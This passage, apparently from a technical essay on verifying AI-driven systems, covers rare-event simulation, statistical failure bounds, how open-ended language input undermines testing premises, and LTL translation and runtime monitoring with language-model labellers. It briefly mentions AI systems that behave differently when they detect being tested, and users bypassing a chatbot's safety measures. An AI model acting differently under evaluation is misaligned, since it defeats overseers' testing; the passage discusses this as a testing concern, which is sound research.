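Budde and colleagues give an example of the same problem, in which a path with a probability of one in a thousand dominates the average they want to estimate. With 500 runs, the textbook 95 percent interval contained the true value only 39 percent of the time, about as often as 500 runs include that path at all.

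Splitting keeps the original distribution and works in stages. The engineer runs the simulator until robustness falls below some level, saves those states, and starts many new runs from each. If one run in 20 reaches the first level, one in 20 of the continuations reaches the second, and one in 25 of those ends in a violation, the overall probability is one in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per stage, each stage yields about 40 or 50 successes, whereas 3,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no violation.

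Splitting needs a simulator that can save and restore its state, and the run must include some randomness after each restore, or all copies of a saved state will behave identically. Runs must also pass through the intermediate levels before they fail. This is doubtful for a network that reads camera images, because it may miss a pedestrian without any earlier decline in the safety margin. One test case failed on the Californian track although its margin in the simulator had been 3.35 metres.

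### Butler and Finelli's limit

Engineers often quote a target of one failure in a billion hours for life-critical software. By the zero-failure bound, showing that software meets this target takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that no statistical method can show this with a feasible amount of testing. They also reject models that extrapolate from the rate at which earlier faults were found.

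They then consider redundancy. Two independent controllers that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in ten billion hours, but experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates, because the tester would have to observe joint failures. Two networks trained on the same simulated people may well brake late for the same person. According to a NASA page that Butler curated, developers of such systems therefore have no choice but to use formal methods.

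Fast simulation weakens this argument by making the required number of runs feasible. For the warehouse vehicle, demonstrating the target takes about 180 billion one-minute runs without a violation. If each takes a hundredth of a second to simulate, a thousand processors would finish in three weeks. But the result would then depend on whether the simulator and the input distribution accurately represent events that happen once in a billion hours, and nobody has data on those.

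The limit matters less for modest targets, because a simulator can feasibly test for a rate of one violation in a thousand runs, or even in a million. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also finds that the reliability levels one can justify scientifically are relatively modest. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

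### A bound that comes from a model

Part-X, which took part in the 2026 falsification competition, offers a shortcut. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, designed it to tell a tester what to conclude when a search finds nothing. It works as follows:

1. Simulate a small number of inputs in a region, beginning with the whole input space.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to their robustness values. This is a statistical model that predicts the robustness of every untried input, with an uncertainty.
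3. If the predictions stay above zero throughout the region, even after subtracting a margin for uncertainty, label it as satisfying the requirement. If they stay below zero after adding the margin, label it as violating.
4. Cut any other region into smaller ones and repeat, until the regions reach a minimum size or the simulations run out.

The result is an estimate of the violating volume, the share of the input space that breaks the requirement. This share equals *p* if all inputs are equally likely.

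Khandait and colleagues print Part-X's 95 percent bounds on this volume but do not analyse them in depth. Results from random search in the same competition can be used to check the bounds, because random search draws inputs uniformly. The table covers inputs in the fixed, step-shaped format. The second column is calculated from the number of simulations random search needed to find a failure, or from the zero-failure bound if it found none in 15,000.

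| Requirement | Violating share, from random search | Part-X attempts that found a violation | Part-X's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | below 1 in 5,000 | 10 of 10 | 0.000558 |
| Car stays in second gear for 2.5 seconds | about 1 in 74 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| CCx: five cars stay more than 7.5 apart | about 1 in 1,400 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| CC4: last two cars regularly at least 8 apart | below 1 in 5,000 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

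A reported upper bound of zero can be compatible with ten violations. An input for the five cars consists of 40 numbers. A set of failures that spans a tenth of the range of each number fills only 10⁻⁴⁰ of the space, but a guided search might still find it. The zero may also be the result of rounding. The smallest non-zero bounds in the competition's table, such as 0.000027, appear to be rounded to six decimal places, so a printed zero may stand for anything below 0.0000005.

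However, the random search results rule out this explanation for CCx and the second-gear requirement. Random search found a violation of CCx in six of ten attempts, which would be practically impossible if fewer than one input in two million violated it. Part-X's upper bound is more than a thousand times too low for CCx and even further off for second gear.

The most likely cause is the Gaussian process. In the competition, Part-X began with 20 simulations per region, which is very few for a function of 40 numbers. The model assumes that robustness varies smoothly within a region, so it can miss a narrow dip between the sampled points. Gear requirements cause another problem because their robustness is often the same for many inputs. If all the sampled values in a region are equal, the model's estimated variance is zero, so it predicts that value throughout the region with complete certainty.

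For CC4, Part-X found no violation in either input format and again printed zero. Reading that zero as "no violations" would be wrong, because two other tools, CRLFal and ForeSee, each found violations in 8 of 10 attempts with fixed-format inputs. The violating volume may still be tiny, since random search found nothing either. By counting alone, 2,000 random runs without a violation would support a bound of only about one in 670, so nearly all of the confidence beyond that comes from the model.

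If robustness is a smooth function of a few inputs, a model of this kind could give a tighter bound than counting, and it also shows where the violations lie. An engineer should compare the bound with a few thousand plain random runs before relying on it.

### Independent runs from the conditions of use

Counting failures requires no assumption about smoothness, but every bound computed from a sample assumes that the runs are independent and that their conditions come from the same distribution as those in which people will use the system.

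The assumption that runs are independent is easier to violate than it seems. Suppose the warehouse engineer has recordings of 30 people walking and replays each one 100 times with different sensor errors. The zero-failure bound for 3,000 runs is one in a thousand. But if the outcome depends mainly on how the person walks, the engineer effectively has only 30 independent runs, and the bound is nearly 10 percent. Guided searches violate the assumption by design. Retraining a network on its failures and then testing it on the same inputs also violates it.

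Checking that the simulated conditions match actual use is harder, because running more simulations cannot reveal a mismatch. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, so its success rate of 55.2 percent would fall at an airport where most aircraft taxi at that time.

Even when conditions in use differ from those in the test, the engineer can sometimes bound the failure rate. If no situation is more than *M* times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most *M* times the tested rate. For example, people might walk toward the vehicle in 5 percent of the simulated runs but in half of real encounters during a shift change. If everything else stays the same, *M* is 10, and a bound of one violation in a thousand becomes one in a hundred.

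No such factor exists for a situation the simulator never produces. If every simulated person stands upright, even a billion runs without a violation give no bound on the probability of failure when a worker is kneeling in the aisle.

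## The assumptions that open-ended language input puts in doubt

An engineer who learns that workers kneel in the aisle can add kneeling people to the simulator and repeat the runs. Spoken instructions are harder to add. Suppose the warehouse vehicle now has the language model from the first section, which turns speech into a destination and a target speed for the network π. The speed limit near people stays the same. The testing methods relied on five premises that nobody had to spell out while the inputs were numbers:

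1. The tester can declare the set of possible inputs.
2. Nearby inputs lead to similar enough behaviour to guide a search.
3. The tester can draw inputs from a distribution like that of actual use.
4. The trace shows whether each proposition is true.
5. The system behaves under test as it does in use.

Neither method needs all five premises. Falsification does not need premise 3, because a counterexample is valid however rare it is, and it needs premise 2 only to find failures faster than random search would. Statistical model checking with plain random runs does not need premise 2, but it gives no useful bound without premise 3.

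### Declaring what a person may say

The engineer can declare the walking speed in one line, as between −1.5 and 1.5 metres per second. The engineer could declare the instructions just as briefly, as any sequence of up to 30 words, but almost every such sequence is gibberish. A narrower declaration, such as 500 sentence patterns about bays, pallets and speeds, leaves out a worker's shout of "my foot's under the pallet" or an order given half in Polish.

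Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same dilemma for a car in rush-hour traffic. They write that it may be impossible even to define all the variables of such an environment, and that a model broad enough to include every behaviour would probably produce too many spurious bug reports to be useful.

A throttle signal with ten control points makes a good comparison, since it is a typical input for a falsification tool:

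| | Throttle, ten control points | Instruction, 30 words |
|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | About 10²⁰ in steps of one percent | 10¹²⁰ with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, or 10³⁰ if only ten words make sense at each place |
| Coarse cover of the space | 59,049 signals made from the values 0, 50 and 100 | None known |
| Distance between two inputs | Largest difference in throttle | Number of changed words, or distance between embeddings |
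| What came before | The car's starting state | Everything said earlier in the conversation |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers.

The second row matters more than the size of the space. Nobody can simulate 10²⁰ throttle signals either, but each of them stays within 25 percentage points, at every control point, of one of the 59,049 signals. Simulating those 59,049 takes about ten minutes at a hundredth of a second per run. For some systems, an engineer can also supply what Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan call a discrepancy function, which bounds how far apart two traces can get, given how far apart they started. A few simulations can then cover all the starting points around them, but nobody knows how to write such a function for sentences.

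The last row adds a difficulty unrelated to size, because the meaning of an instruction depends on the conversation before it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) defines a turn of conversation as a question together with the full preceding history. "Same again, but quicker" therefore means something different each time a worker says it. After twenty instructions of 30 words, the model's input is 600 words long. A tester who starts every run with an empty conversation never tests the vehicle with the accumulated history it has for most of its shift.

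### Close in wording, close in meaning

If distance means the number of changed words, premise 2 is false for any system that understands language. The orders "Wait until the crossing is clear" and "Don't wait until the crossing is clear" differ by one word, but a flawless system would have to treat them in opposite ways. It would also do much the same thing when told "Go easy, we've got visitors" as when told "Keep well below your usual speed while guests are touring the building", although these orders have almost no words in common.

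If distance means difference in meaning, a flawless system would satisfy the premise, but actual robots often don't. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) tested π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model, in simulated tabletop scenes, with 50 object layouts for each wording. The model succeeded every time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2 percent of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". A hot plate is not quite a stove, but results also varied widely when the instruction named the stove. The model succeeded every time with "fire up the stove" and only 6 percent of the time with "turn on the stove".

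Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs of wordings for this model without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they expect about 21 of the significant differences to be due to chance. A gap between 100 and 6 percent over 50 layouts is too large to be one of them. However, a language model proposed the pairs based on earlier results, so they are not a fair sample of rewordings.

The most discouraging result for a search comes from a related model, π₀. Adding the word "purple" before "eggplant" raised its success rate by 61 percentage points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. An optimiser that had learned from the first task whether to add or remove the word would make the wrong choice on the second.

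Automatic measures of meaning are also unreliable. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase robot instructions, and kept only the paraphrases that a second model judged equivalent and whose embeddings were close enough to the original's. A single researcher, who knew the hypotheses, then read the 240 paraphrases used in the tests and judged that 78 changed the task. If about a third of the paraphrases that pass such a filter change the task, the filter is a poor guide for a search.

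Changes in the instructions' meaning do not explain the robots' failures in that study. One model, OpenVLA, fell from 85.6 percent success with its training instruction to 47.6 percent with a paraphrase, and the drop was about the same when Li and colleagues counted only the paraphrases that the human reader had accepted.

The fault may also lie beyond the part that handles language. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that replacing a single internal feature in a model given a paraphrase raised success from 60 to 96 percent. It concludes that the language part had kept the correct task information and the action part mishandled it. Two sentences can therefore have similar representations inside the language model and still lead to different movements, so a tester has to run the whole loop.

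Training can partly restore premise 2. Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on paraphrased instructions for about an hour, and the average loss from a paraphrase disappeared. A control model given the same extra training on the original wording still lost 32 points. Yet the π₀ model in the eggplant example had also trained on rephrased instructions. The two studies used different models and measured different things. Li and colleagues report an average over paraphrases, while Watts and Cui searched for the largest gaps, as a falsification search does. The average is therefore of little use in predicting what a falsification search would find.

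A robot can also pass every rewording test by ignoring its instructions. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), the success rate of a policy named ACT fell by less than one percent under paraphrase, and by hardly more when it received random words. The researchers suspect that it disregards the instruction. Li and colleagues check for this by giving the robot the instruction for a different task in the same scene. If it still completes the original task, its stability under rewording is not evidence that it understands instructions.

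The same benchmark offers a little support for premise 2. Two-armed π₀.₅ lost 64 percent of its success with a paraphrase, 72 percent with no instruction, 88 percent with another task's instruction and 91 percent with random words. Averaged over many tasks, the model's behaviour gets worse as the language differs more from its training data. A tester can use this to decide where to begin, but it does not help in choosing between two paraphrases.

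### The best models across repeats and variants

These robots run on fairly small models, so their sensitivity might be a temporary weakness. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran tests that included the strongest models available. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that people find easy, and put each question to 18 models six times. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent when they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four repeats.

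Requiring sixteen correct answers in a row will lower a score, so premise 2 has to be judged by how the failures cluster. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 97.8 percent on single tries and 97.5 percent when it had to answer the same question correctly four times. Repetition barely lowered its score because it usually failed a question every time or not at all. Requiring the same consistency across all four neighbouring questions in a family lowered the score more, to 92.4 percent. If failures on the four questions had been independent, the score would have been 90.4 percent, so a correct answer to one question was only slightly informative about the next.

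The pattern holds more widely. For each of the top 12 models, between 61 and 85 percent of the families with any failure had exactly one question that the model failed, and it answered the other three correctly on all six tries. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A search that tests a neighbouring variant gets no sign that a failure is one edit away, especially because each result is either right or wrong, with no margin for the search to reduce.

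Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the 86 percent is not a failure rate for everyday requests. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and the top nine models did better on text alone, scoring 83 to 97 percent on the strict measure. Some variants also change the correct answer, so the families test more than paraphrase and expose another kind of error. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and either solved the well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. A vehicle that makes this error might wait when told "don't wait until the crossing is clear", because the usual order is much more common.

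### Speakers, traces and tests

For premise 3, an engineer can record how fast people walk in the warehouse for a month and sample from the recordings. Ten thousand logged instructions, each simulated once, likewise support a bound on future failures as long as people go on speaking as they did. But workers change their wording when the vehicle misunderstands them, and they pass on tricks to each other, so the distribution of instructions depends on the system under test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem for self-driving cars, whose safety record may stop applying once human drivers get used to the cars and drive more aggressively.

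Premise 4 still holds for the vehicle's original requirement, which refers only to distance and speed. An instruction cannot change whether the vehicle was moving at 0.6 metres per second next to a person. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) similarly distinguishes small, stable requirements, such as speed limits, from the intent of a new instruction, which is harder to specify. "Go easy", "stay behind Maria" and "stop if anyone looks worried" each create a new requirement, and the record of *d* and *v* does not show whether the vehicle met it. Someone or something must first translate the instruction into a formal requirement. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, identify this translation as the bottleneck in checking agents driven by language models.

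Premise 5 was fairly safe for π alone, because π receives a distance and a speed, and 3.2 metres is the same number in a simulator and in an aisle. A language model receives far more, including any signs in the wording that it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues worry about systems that behave differently when they detect such signs.

The premise can also fail because a provider replaces the model. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their benchmark, Google withdrew one of the models they had used to select questions and routed requests for it to a successor. An engineer who rents a language model could likewise find that the vehicle in the aisle no longer runs the one that passed the tests. Even an unchanged model may behave differently when given the same input. Li and colleagues ran a nominally deterministic robot policy twice from the same 500 starting states, and 4 percent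 of the outcomes differed because of rounding in the hardware.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

Researchers have argued for years about how much anyone can guarantee for systems like this, though mostly with proof in mind.

Seshia and colleagues describe verification as having three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a requirement. Learned components complicate all three. For instance, nobody can say precisely what it means for a module to distinguish humans from other objects. Seshia and colleagues suggest leaving the component unspecified and writing the requirement for the whole system, such as keeping a minimum distance from any object. They also suggest working out which assumptions about the environment are enough to guarantee the requirement, then monitoring those assumptions while the system runs. For the warehouse vehicle, one such assumption is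 that nobody first appears less than 4.5 metres ahead.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee. A verifier would derive it from a safety specification and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. They consider testing alone inadequate, and point out that users bypassed ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

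They acknowledge that the guarantee is relative to the world model, and give a simple way to account for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the warehouse vehicle's 600 steps, an ε of one in ten thousand gives a lower bound of 94 percent. Raising that bound to 99.9 percent requires an ε below 1.7 in a million. To model people, they propose a set of possible behaviours, all of which the proof must cover. The warehouse model already treats walking speeds this way.

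Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that we should not expect strong guarantees in the physical world, because proofs will at best concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of it. In his example, engineers proved that the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard program had no internal design errors, but not that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Dickson considers it much more reasonable to use formal models for rough estimates of failure rates.

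*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which quotes these passages, accepts that the guarantees are about a model but says the model doesn't have to be exact. For example, a statement that the temperature stays below 50 can be true without giving the exact temperature. A proof can also put an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out, and a monitor can switch to a cautious backup controller when observations don't match the model.

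This reply is convincing for walking speeds, where a limit of 1.5 metres per second covers everyone who doesn't run. For speech, the only safe assumption is that people may say anything, and without a reliable model of the language component, a proof must allow for it to output any destination and any target speed. The proof could still succeed if π slows down near people whatever target it receives, but it wouldn't show that the vehicle went where the worker asked. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with chatbots, because specifying that one never gives "harmful" advice would take a very detailed world model, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

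Some of these objections do not affect testing. Dickson doubts that anyone can measure the state of the world completely enough to start a proof, but a falsification search needs only one starting state, which the tester chooses. If a counterexample recurs on the real vehicle, the vehicle has a fault, however crude the simulator was.

Other objections apply fully to testing. A simulator is also a world model, so a bound from simulated runs depends on it in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues deny premises 3 and 5 when they object that testing assumes similar inputs in validation and in use. Seshia and colleagues count simulation-based searches for violations as formal verification, and their doubts about defining environments and requirements concern premises 1 and 4. Premise 2 hardly figures in the dispute, because a proof covers every declared input without relying on inference from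 neighbouring inputs. A tester who searches for violations has to infer something about untested inputs from their neighbours, and a sentence's neighbours are poor evidence about it.

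## Deciding whether words satisfy a formula

To check the warehouse vehicle's speed limit, a monitor reads *d* and *v* from the trace and evaluates the formula. An agent that handles customers' orders by chat leaves a trace made of sentences, and its requirements also start out as sentences. To test it, someone has to translate the English requirement into a formula, and a labelling function has to translate the conversation into true-or-false propositions. An error in either translation can make the verdict wrong, even if the other translation is correct.

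### From English to a formula

Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, language models got the meaning right in only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation for giving planning software a starting state and a goal. These figures are the scores of two models in *Planetarium* by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024). GPT-4o scored 24.8 percent with no examples in its prompt. Gemma 2 27B, an open model, scored 34.2 percent after extra training on the task, the best result in the tests.

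Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1 percent were valid PDDL and 94.4 percent described a problem that a planner could solve. So in about seven cases out of ten, the planner would have returned a working plan for the wrong task.

Some of the errors were less serious than they sound. The models often added object types that were not in the supplied definitions, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to PDDL examples in the training data. The models also date from 2024. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tried six newer models on goals written by video-game testers and reported significant progress, with occasional failures due to ambiguous wording or to limits in how the PDDL model represents the game.

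Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test for LTL in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They generated 897 random formulas, turned them into English with fixed templates, and had three language models rephrase the sentences. Five models then translated the sentences back into LTL. A program counted an answer as correct if it held on exactly the same traces as the original formula, even if it was written differently. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 67.7 percent correct, or 69.0 percent with examples in the prompt. GPT-5.5 scored 62.8 percent without examples and 66.8 percent with them. Both models now have stronger successors. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, but depended much less on the length of the English sentence.

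Random formulas with up to nine nested temporal operators are harder than anything a warehouse manager is likely to write. But Opus 4.7 got only 48.4 percent right on another version of the same benchmark, which uses instructions for a robot that moves between coloured regions. In that version, it had to work out which proposition each phrase referred to, as well as the logical structure.

Results for translating engineers' own requirements vary a lot. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, and GPT-4o translated 49 of them correctly. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), current models scored close to perfect on most of the benchmark. They did best when each phrase of a requirement corresponded directly to an operator or a proposition. All of them perfectly translated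 one requirement that the researchers had rated as hard.

A tester with ten fixed rules can ask an expert to check all ten formulas, so it would be tolerable if only half were correct before the check. But when a worker gives an instruction such as "stay behind Maria" while the vehicle is running, no expert is there to check its formula.

### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

The four formulas below are all well-formed LTL, and all resemble the rule "do not ship before payment is confirmed". In them, *ship* is true at the step when the agent orders the dispatch, and *paid* is true at the step when the payment is confirmed.

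| Formula | Paid, then shipped | Cancelled, neither happens | Shipped, never paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬*ship* U *paid* | pass | fail (wrong) | fail |
| G (*ship* → *paid*) | fail (wrong) | pass | fail |
| G (*paid* → F *ship*) | pass | pass | pass (wrong) |
| (¬*ship* U *paid*) ∨ G ¬*ship* | pass | pass | fail |

The first formula requires the payment to arrive eventually, so a cancelled order violates it. The second requires the payment and the dispatch to happen in the same step. The implication in the third points the wrong way, so the formula restricts what happens after a payment but allows goods to leave without one. Most models made the same error on one requirement in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. Only the fourth formula gives the right verdict on all three runs.

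Some sentences have no single correct formula. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, give the example "every request is followed by a grant", which could mean that the grant comes in the same step, in the next one, or at any later time. They tested their translation tool on 36 difficult requirements. Its formula matched the expert's in 50.0 percent of cases, or 63.9 percent when they also accepted other plausible readings. The tool adds solved examples of similar requirements to the prompt. When they changed the formula stored with one such example, the model's interpretation of the new sentence changed with it. A team could use this to get the model to follow its own conventions.

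The obvious safeguard is to have the person who wrote the requirement check the formula. In the pipeline of Bayat and colleagues, a program translates the formula back into English with fixed templates, and the user confirms the result before the pipeline continues. This would probably not catch the error in the first formula in the table. The translation would read "not ship" holds until "paid" holds, and most people would approve it because the English word "until" leaves open whether the payment ever comes. Showing the user the cancelled order and asking whether it breaks the rule would expose the problem. According to Andresel and colleagues, a tool called LLMon does roughly this by generating several readings of the requirement and showing runs on which they differ.

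On the same 36 requirements, the score of an earlier tool called nl2spec rose from 44.4 to 86.1 percent when users could correct its interpretation of individual phrases.

A second language model is a less reliable checker. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, compared several models' verdicts with those of human experts on translations of natural language into a logic that describes what groups of agents can enforce. The strongest proprietary models did worst because they rejected too many faithful translations, while the verdicts of the open Llama 3.3 70B matched the experts' most closely. Any accuracy figure based on a model's verdicts therefore needs a comparison with human verdicts first.

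Software can at least detect contradictions between formulas. A tool by Andresel and colleagues once translated "no request shall be granted" as "there are never any requests". Another rule required that some request be made, so a consistency checker reported that no run could satisfy both. But a formula can be consistent with all the others and still not be what the person meant. Professional fact-checkers face a similar problem when they rewrite a public claim so that evidence can settle it. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found no formal specification of that step in any of the 121 works they reviewed.

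### Labelling events and rewriting the formula

Once the formula is right, a tester could give it to a language model together with the whole conversation and ask whether the agent complied. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, divide the work differently. In their method, Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance (TRAC), the language model only has to say what happened at each step, and an ordinary program keeps track of the rule:

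1. The system under test receives an input and produces an output.
2. The labelling function reads the history so far and returns the propositions that are true at this step.
3. The program rewrites the formula into a new one that the rest of the run has to satisfy.
4. If the new formula is simply "true", the verdict is "satisfied". If it is "false", the verdict is "violated". Otherwise the run is still undecided, and the next step begins.

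The rewriting in step 3 is called progression. It replaces each part of the formula as follows:

```
p         True if the labels include p, otherwise False
X φ       φ
G φ       (φ, rewritten) ∧ G φ
F φ       (φ, rewritten) ∨ F φ
φ U ψ     (ψ, rewritten) ∨ ( (φ, rewritten) ∧ (φ U ψ) )
```

"Not", "and" and "or" stay in place while the program rewrites the parts they connect. For the correct version of the shipping rule, there are three cases:

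```
rule                        (¬ship U paid) ∨ G ¬ship

neither label               (False ∨ (True ∧ (¬ship U paid))) ∨ (True ∧ G ¬ship)
                            = the same rule again: undecided

paid                        (True ∨ ...) ∨ ...
                            = True: satisfied

ship without paid           (False ∨ (False ∧ ...)) ∨ (False ∧ ...)
                            = False: violated
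```

The rule stays the same while the customer asks about colours and delivery times. The payment can come two steps later or two thousand, because the program only needs to remember the current formula, not the conversation. TRAC also records every step at which the formula changed, so a person can look up the sentence that caused a verdict.

The tester still has to decide what counts as *paid*. If a customer writes that the money is on its way, a poorly designed labelling function may record a payment. The rule then becomes permanently "true", and the monitor will not flag a violation when the agent ships the goods.

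A variant called TRAC with reset starts the rule afresh after every verdict, so that it can count repeated violations. Here *paid* needs a different definition. The payment satisfies the rule, the rule starts again, and the dispatch in the next step then looks unpaid. The tester can avoid this by treating *paid* as a state that remains true once the payment is confirmed. (Another variant predicts violations and intervenes before they occur.)

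Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if the labelling function is perfect, meaning that it reports every relevant proposition that is true and none that is false. In that case, if the verdict is "violated", no continuation of the run can satisfy the formula, and if the verdict is "satisfied", no continuation can violate it.

The theorem does not guarantee the earliest possible verdict. For example, the formula F *ship* ∧ G ¬*ship* requires the agent to ship eventually and also never to ship. No run can satisfy it, but until the agent ships, rewriting leaves the formula unchanged and TRAC reports the run as undecided. A consistency check before the test would catch such a formula, and researchers who have studied the problem consider it rare in practice. The assumption of perfect labels is much harder to meet.

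### TRAC against language models as judges

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with language models that judged whole logs unaided. The logs came from agents in three text environments: a delivery problem with trucks and 20 packages, a cooking game, and simulated science experiments. The rules included "package 2 should be delivered before package 1" and "if you open a door, go through it in the next step". They calculated each method's F1 score over 40 runs, which is high only if the method finds most of the violations and raises few false alarms.

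TRAC scored highest throughout. Even with a small model as its labelling function, it did better than the largest models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges did not reliably improve when they were also given the true propositions for every step, so they struggled mainly with keeping track of the order of events rather than recognising them.

The comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because TRAC itself produced the correct answers, using labels that a rule-based program had extracted from the environment's state. TRAC's answers and the correct answers therefore follow all the same conventions, such as the step at which a violation counts and what happens after it, while the judges had only the English rules and some examples.

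A second experiment avoids most of this problem, because the judge only has to say whether a complete trace satisfies a rule. Each step of the artificial traces describes something like a red oval next to a deer. The simple rule requires event A and, at some later step, event B. The gap between them ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 and eventually did little better than guessing. The strongest models handled the simple rule well even at long gaps, but when the rule combined 16 possible sequences of events, their accuracy fell as the gap grew. Longer gaps also meant longer traces, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of gap and trace length.

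The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier and had no tools. Current models would probably do better, particularly if they could write a short program to check the order of events, but that program would essentially duplicate TRAC. Since a few lines of code can do this check exactly, there is little reason to use a large model that does it unreliably.

The labels themselves were less accurate than the overall result suggests. This is the share of propositions that three of the six models labelled correctly, and the other three fall within the same ranges:

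| Labelling model | Trucks | Cooking | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

Alamdari and colleagues describe language models as highly effective at this task, which is fair for two of the environments. In the truck problem, however, more than a fifth of the labels were wrong, and using a much larger model made almost no difference. One possible reason is that some propositions there, such as whether a loading area is free, depend on everything loaded and unloaded before, and a model that relies mainly on the current action cannot determine whether they are true.

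### How label errors add up

Suppose an agent must never reveal a customer's address, written G ¬*reveal*, and the labelling function wrongly reports *reveal* in 1 percent of steps, independently each time. A compliant run of 100 steps has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, chance of raising no false alarm, so the monitor flags 63 percent of compliant runs. If one run in a hundred breaks the rule and the monitor catches every violation, fewer than 2 percent of the flagged runs contain one. To keep false alarms to 5 percent of compliant runs, the labelling function can make this mistake in only about one step in 2,000.

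With an "eventually" rule, the same kind of error hides violations instead. If an agent must eventually answer a complaint but never does, and the labelling function wrongly reports an answer in 1 percent of steps, the monitor will pass 63 percent of these 100-step runs. Such errors can also hide violations of the shipping rule. If the agent ships an unpaid order at step 30, there is a 26 percent chance that a false *paid* label has satisfied the rule at or before that step. A labelling function with 99 percent accuracy can therefore make a monitor far too strict or far too lenient, depending on the formula.

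In a falsification search, false alarms are mostly a nuisance. The tester reads the step that TRAC recorded and discards the run if the label was wrong. Statistical model checking needs more care, because the share of flagged runs is no longer the share of violations. If *f* is the probability of flagging a compliant run and *s* the probability of flagging a violating one, the true violation rate follows from the observed rate *q*:

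```
p = (q − f) / (s − f)
```

The formula works well only if *f* is small. With *f* = 0.634, *s* = 1 and 64 percent of runs flagged, the estimate of *p* is 1.6 percent. If *f* is really 0.624, the estimate becomes 4.3 percent. Nobody could measure *f* precisely enough to show that an agent fails less than once in a thousand runs.

It is usually better to have people read a sample. Reading the flagged runs removes the false alarms, but the tester also needs a random sample of the runs the monitor passed. If readers find no violation in a sample of 299, the zero-failure bound from statistical model checking gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of the passed runs are violations. The required sample grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate the tester wants to rule out.

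Several labelling models could vote. If three models each make the false report in 1 percent of steps and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only 0.03 percent of steps, and the share of compliant 100-step runs that the monitor flags falls from 63 to about 3 percent. But language models learn from much the same text and may misread the same sentences. In the truck problem, all six models scored between 77 and 79 percent, which is what one would expect if they made the same mistakes, though it does not prove that they did. If they did, a vote would change little.

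Errors can also cluster within a run. If a labelling function mislabels one company's standard greeting, and that greeting appears in every step of 1 percent of the runs, the error rate per step is still 1 percent but the monitor wrongly flags only 1 percent of runs. Testers therefore cannot calculate the error rate per run from the error rate per step alone, and have to measure it on complete runs.

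The most worrying errors are those that the labelling model shares with the agent. An agent that mistakes a promise to pay for a payment will ship too early, and a labelling function built on the same model may make the same mistake and pass the run. The safest remedy is to use records instead of interpreting words wherever records exist. The payment system records whether the money has arrived, and the dispatch order is a command that the agent has to send to other software. If *paid* and *ship* are taken from these records, the rule can be checked without a language model. This remedy is not available for a rule such as "greet the customer warmly", because no record shows whether a greeting was warm.

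### Recovering a margin

Labels also discard the graded score that guides most falsification searches. An agent that nearly reveals an address and one that only talks about lamps both get the label "false", so the search is on a plateau, as with the gear requirements.

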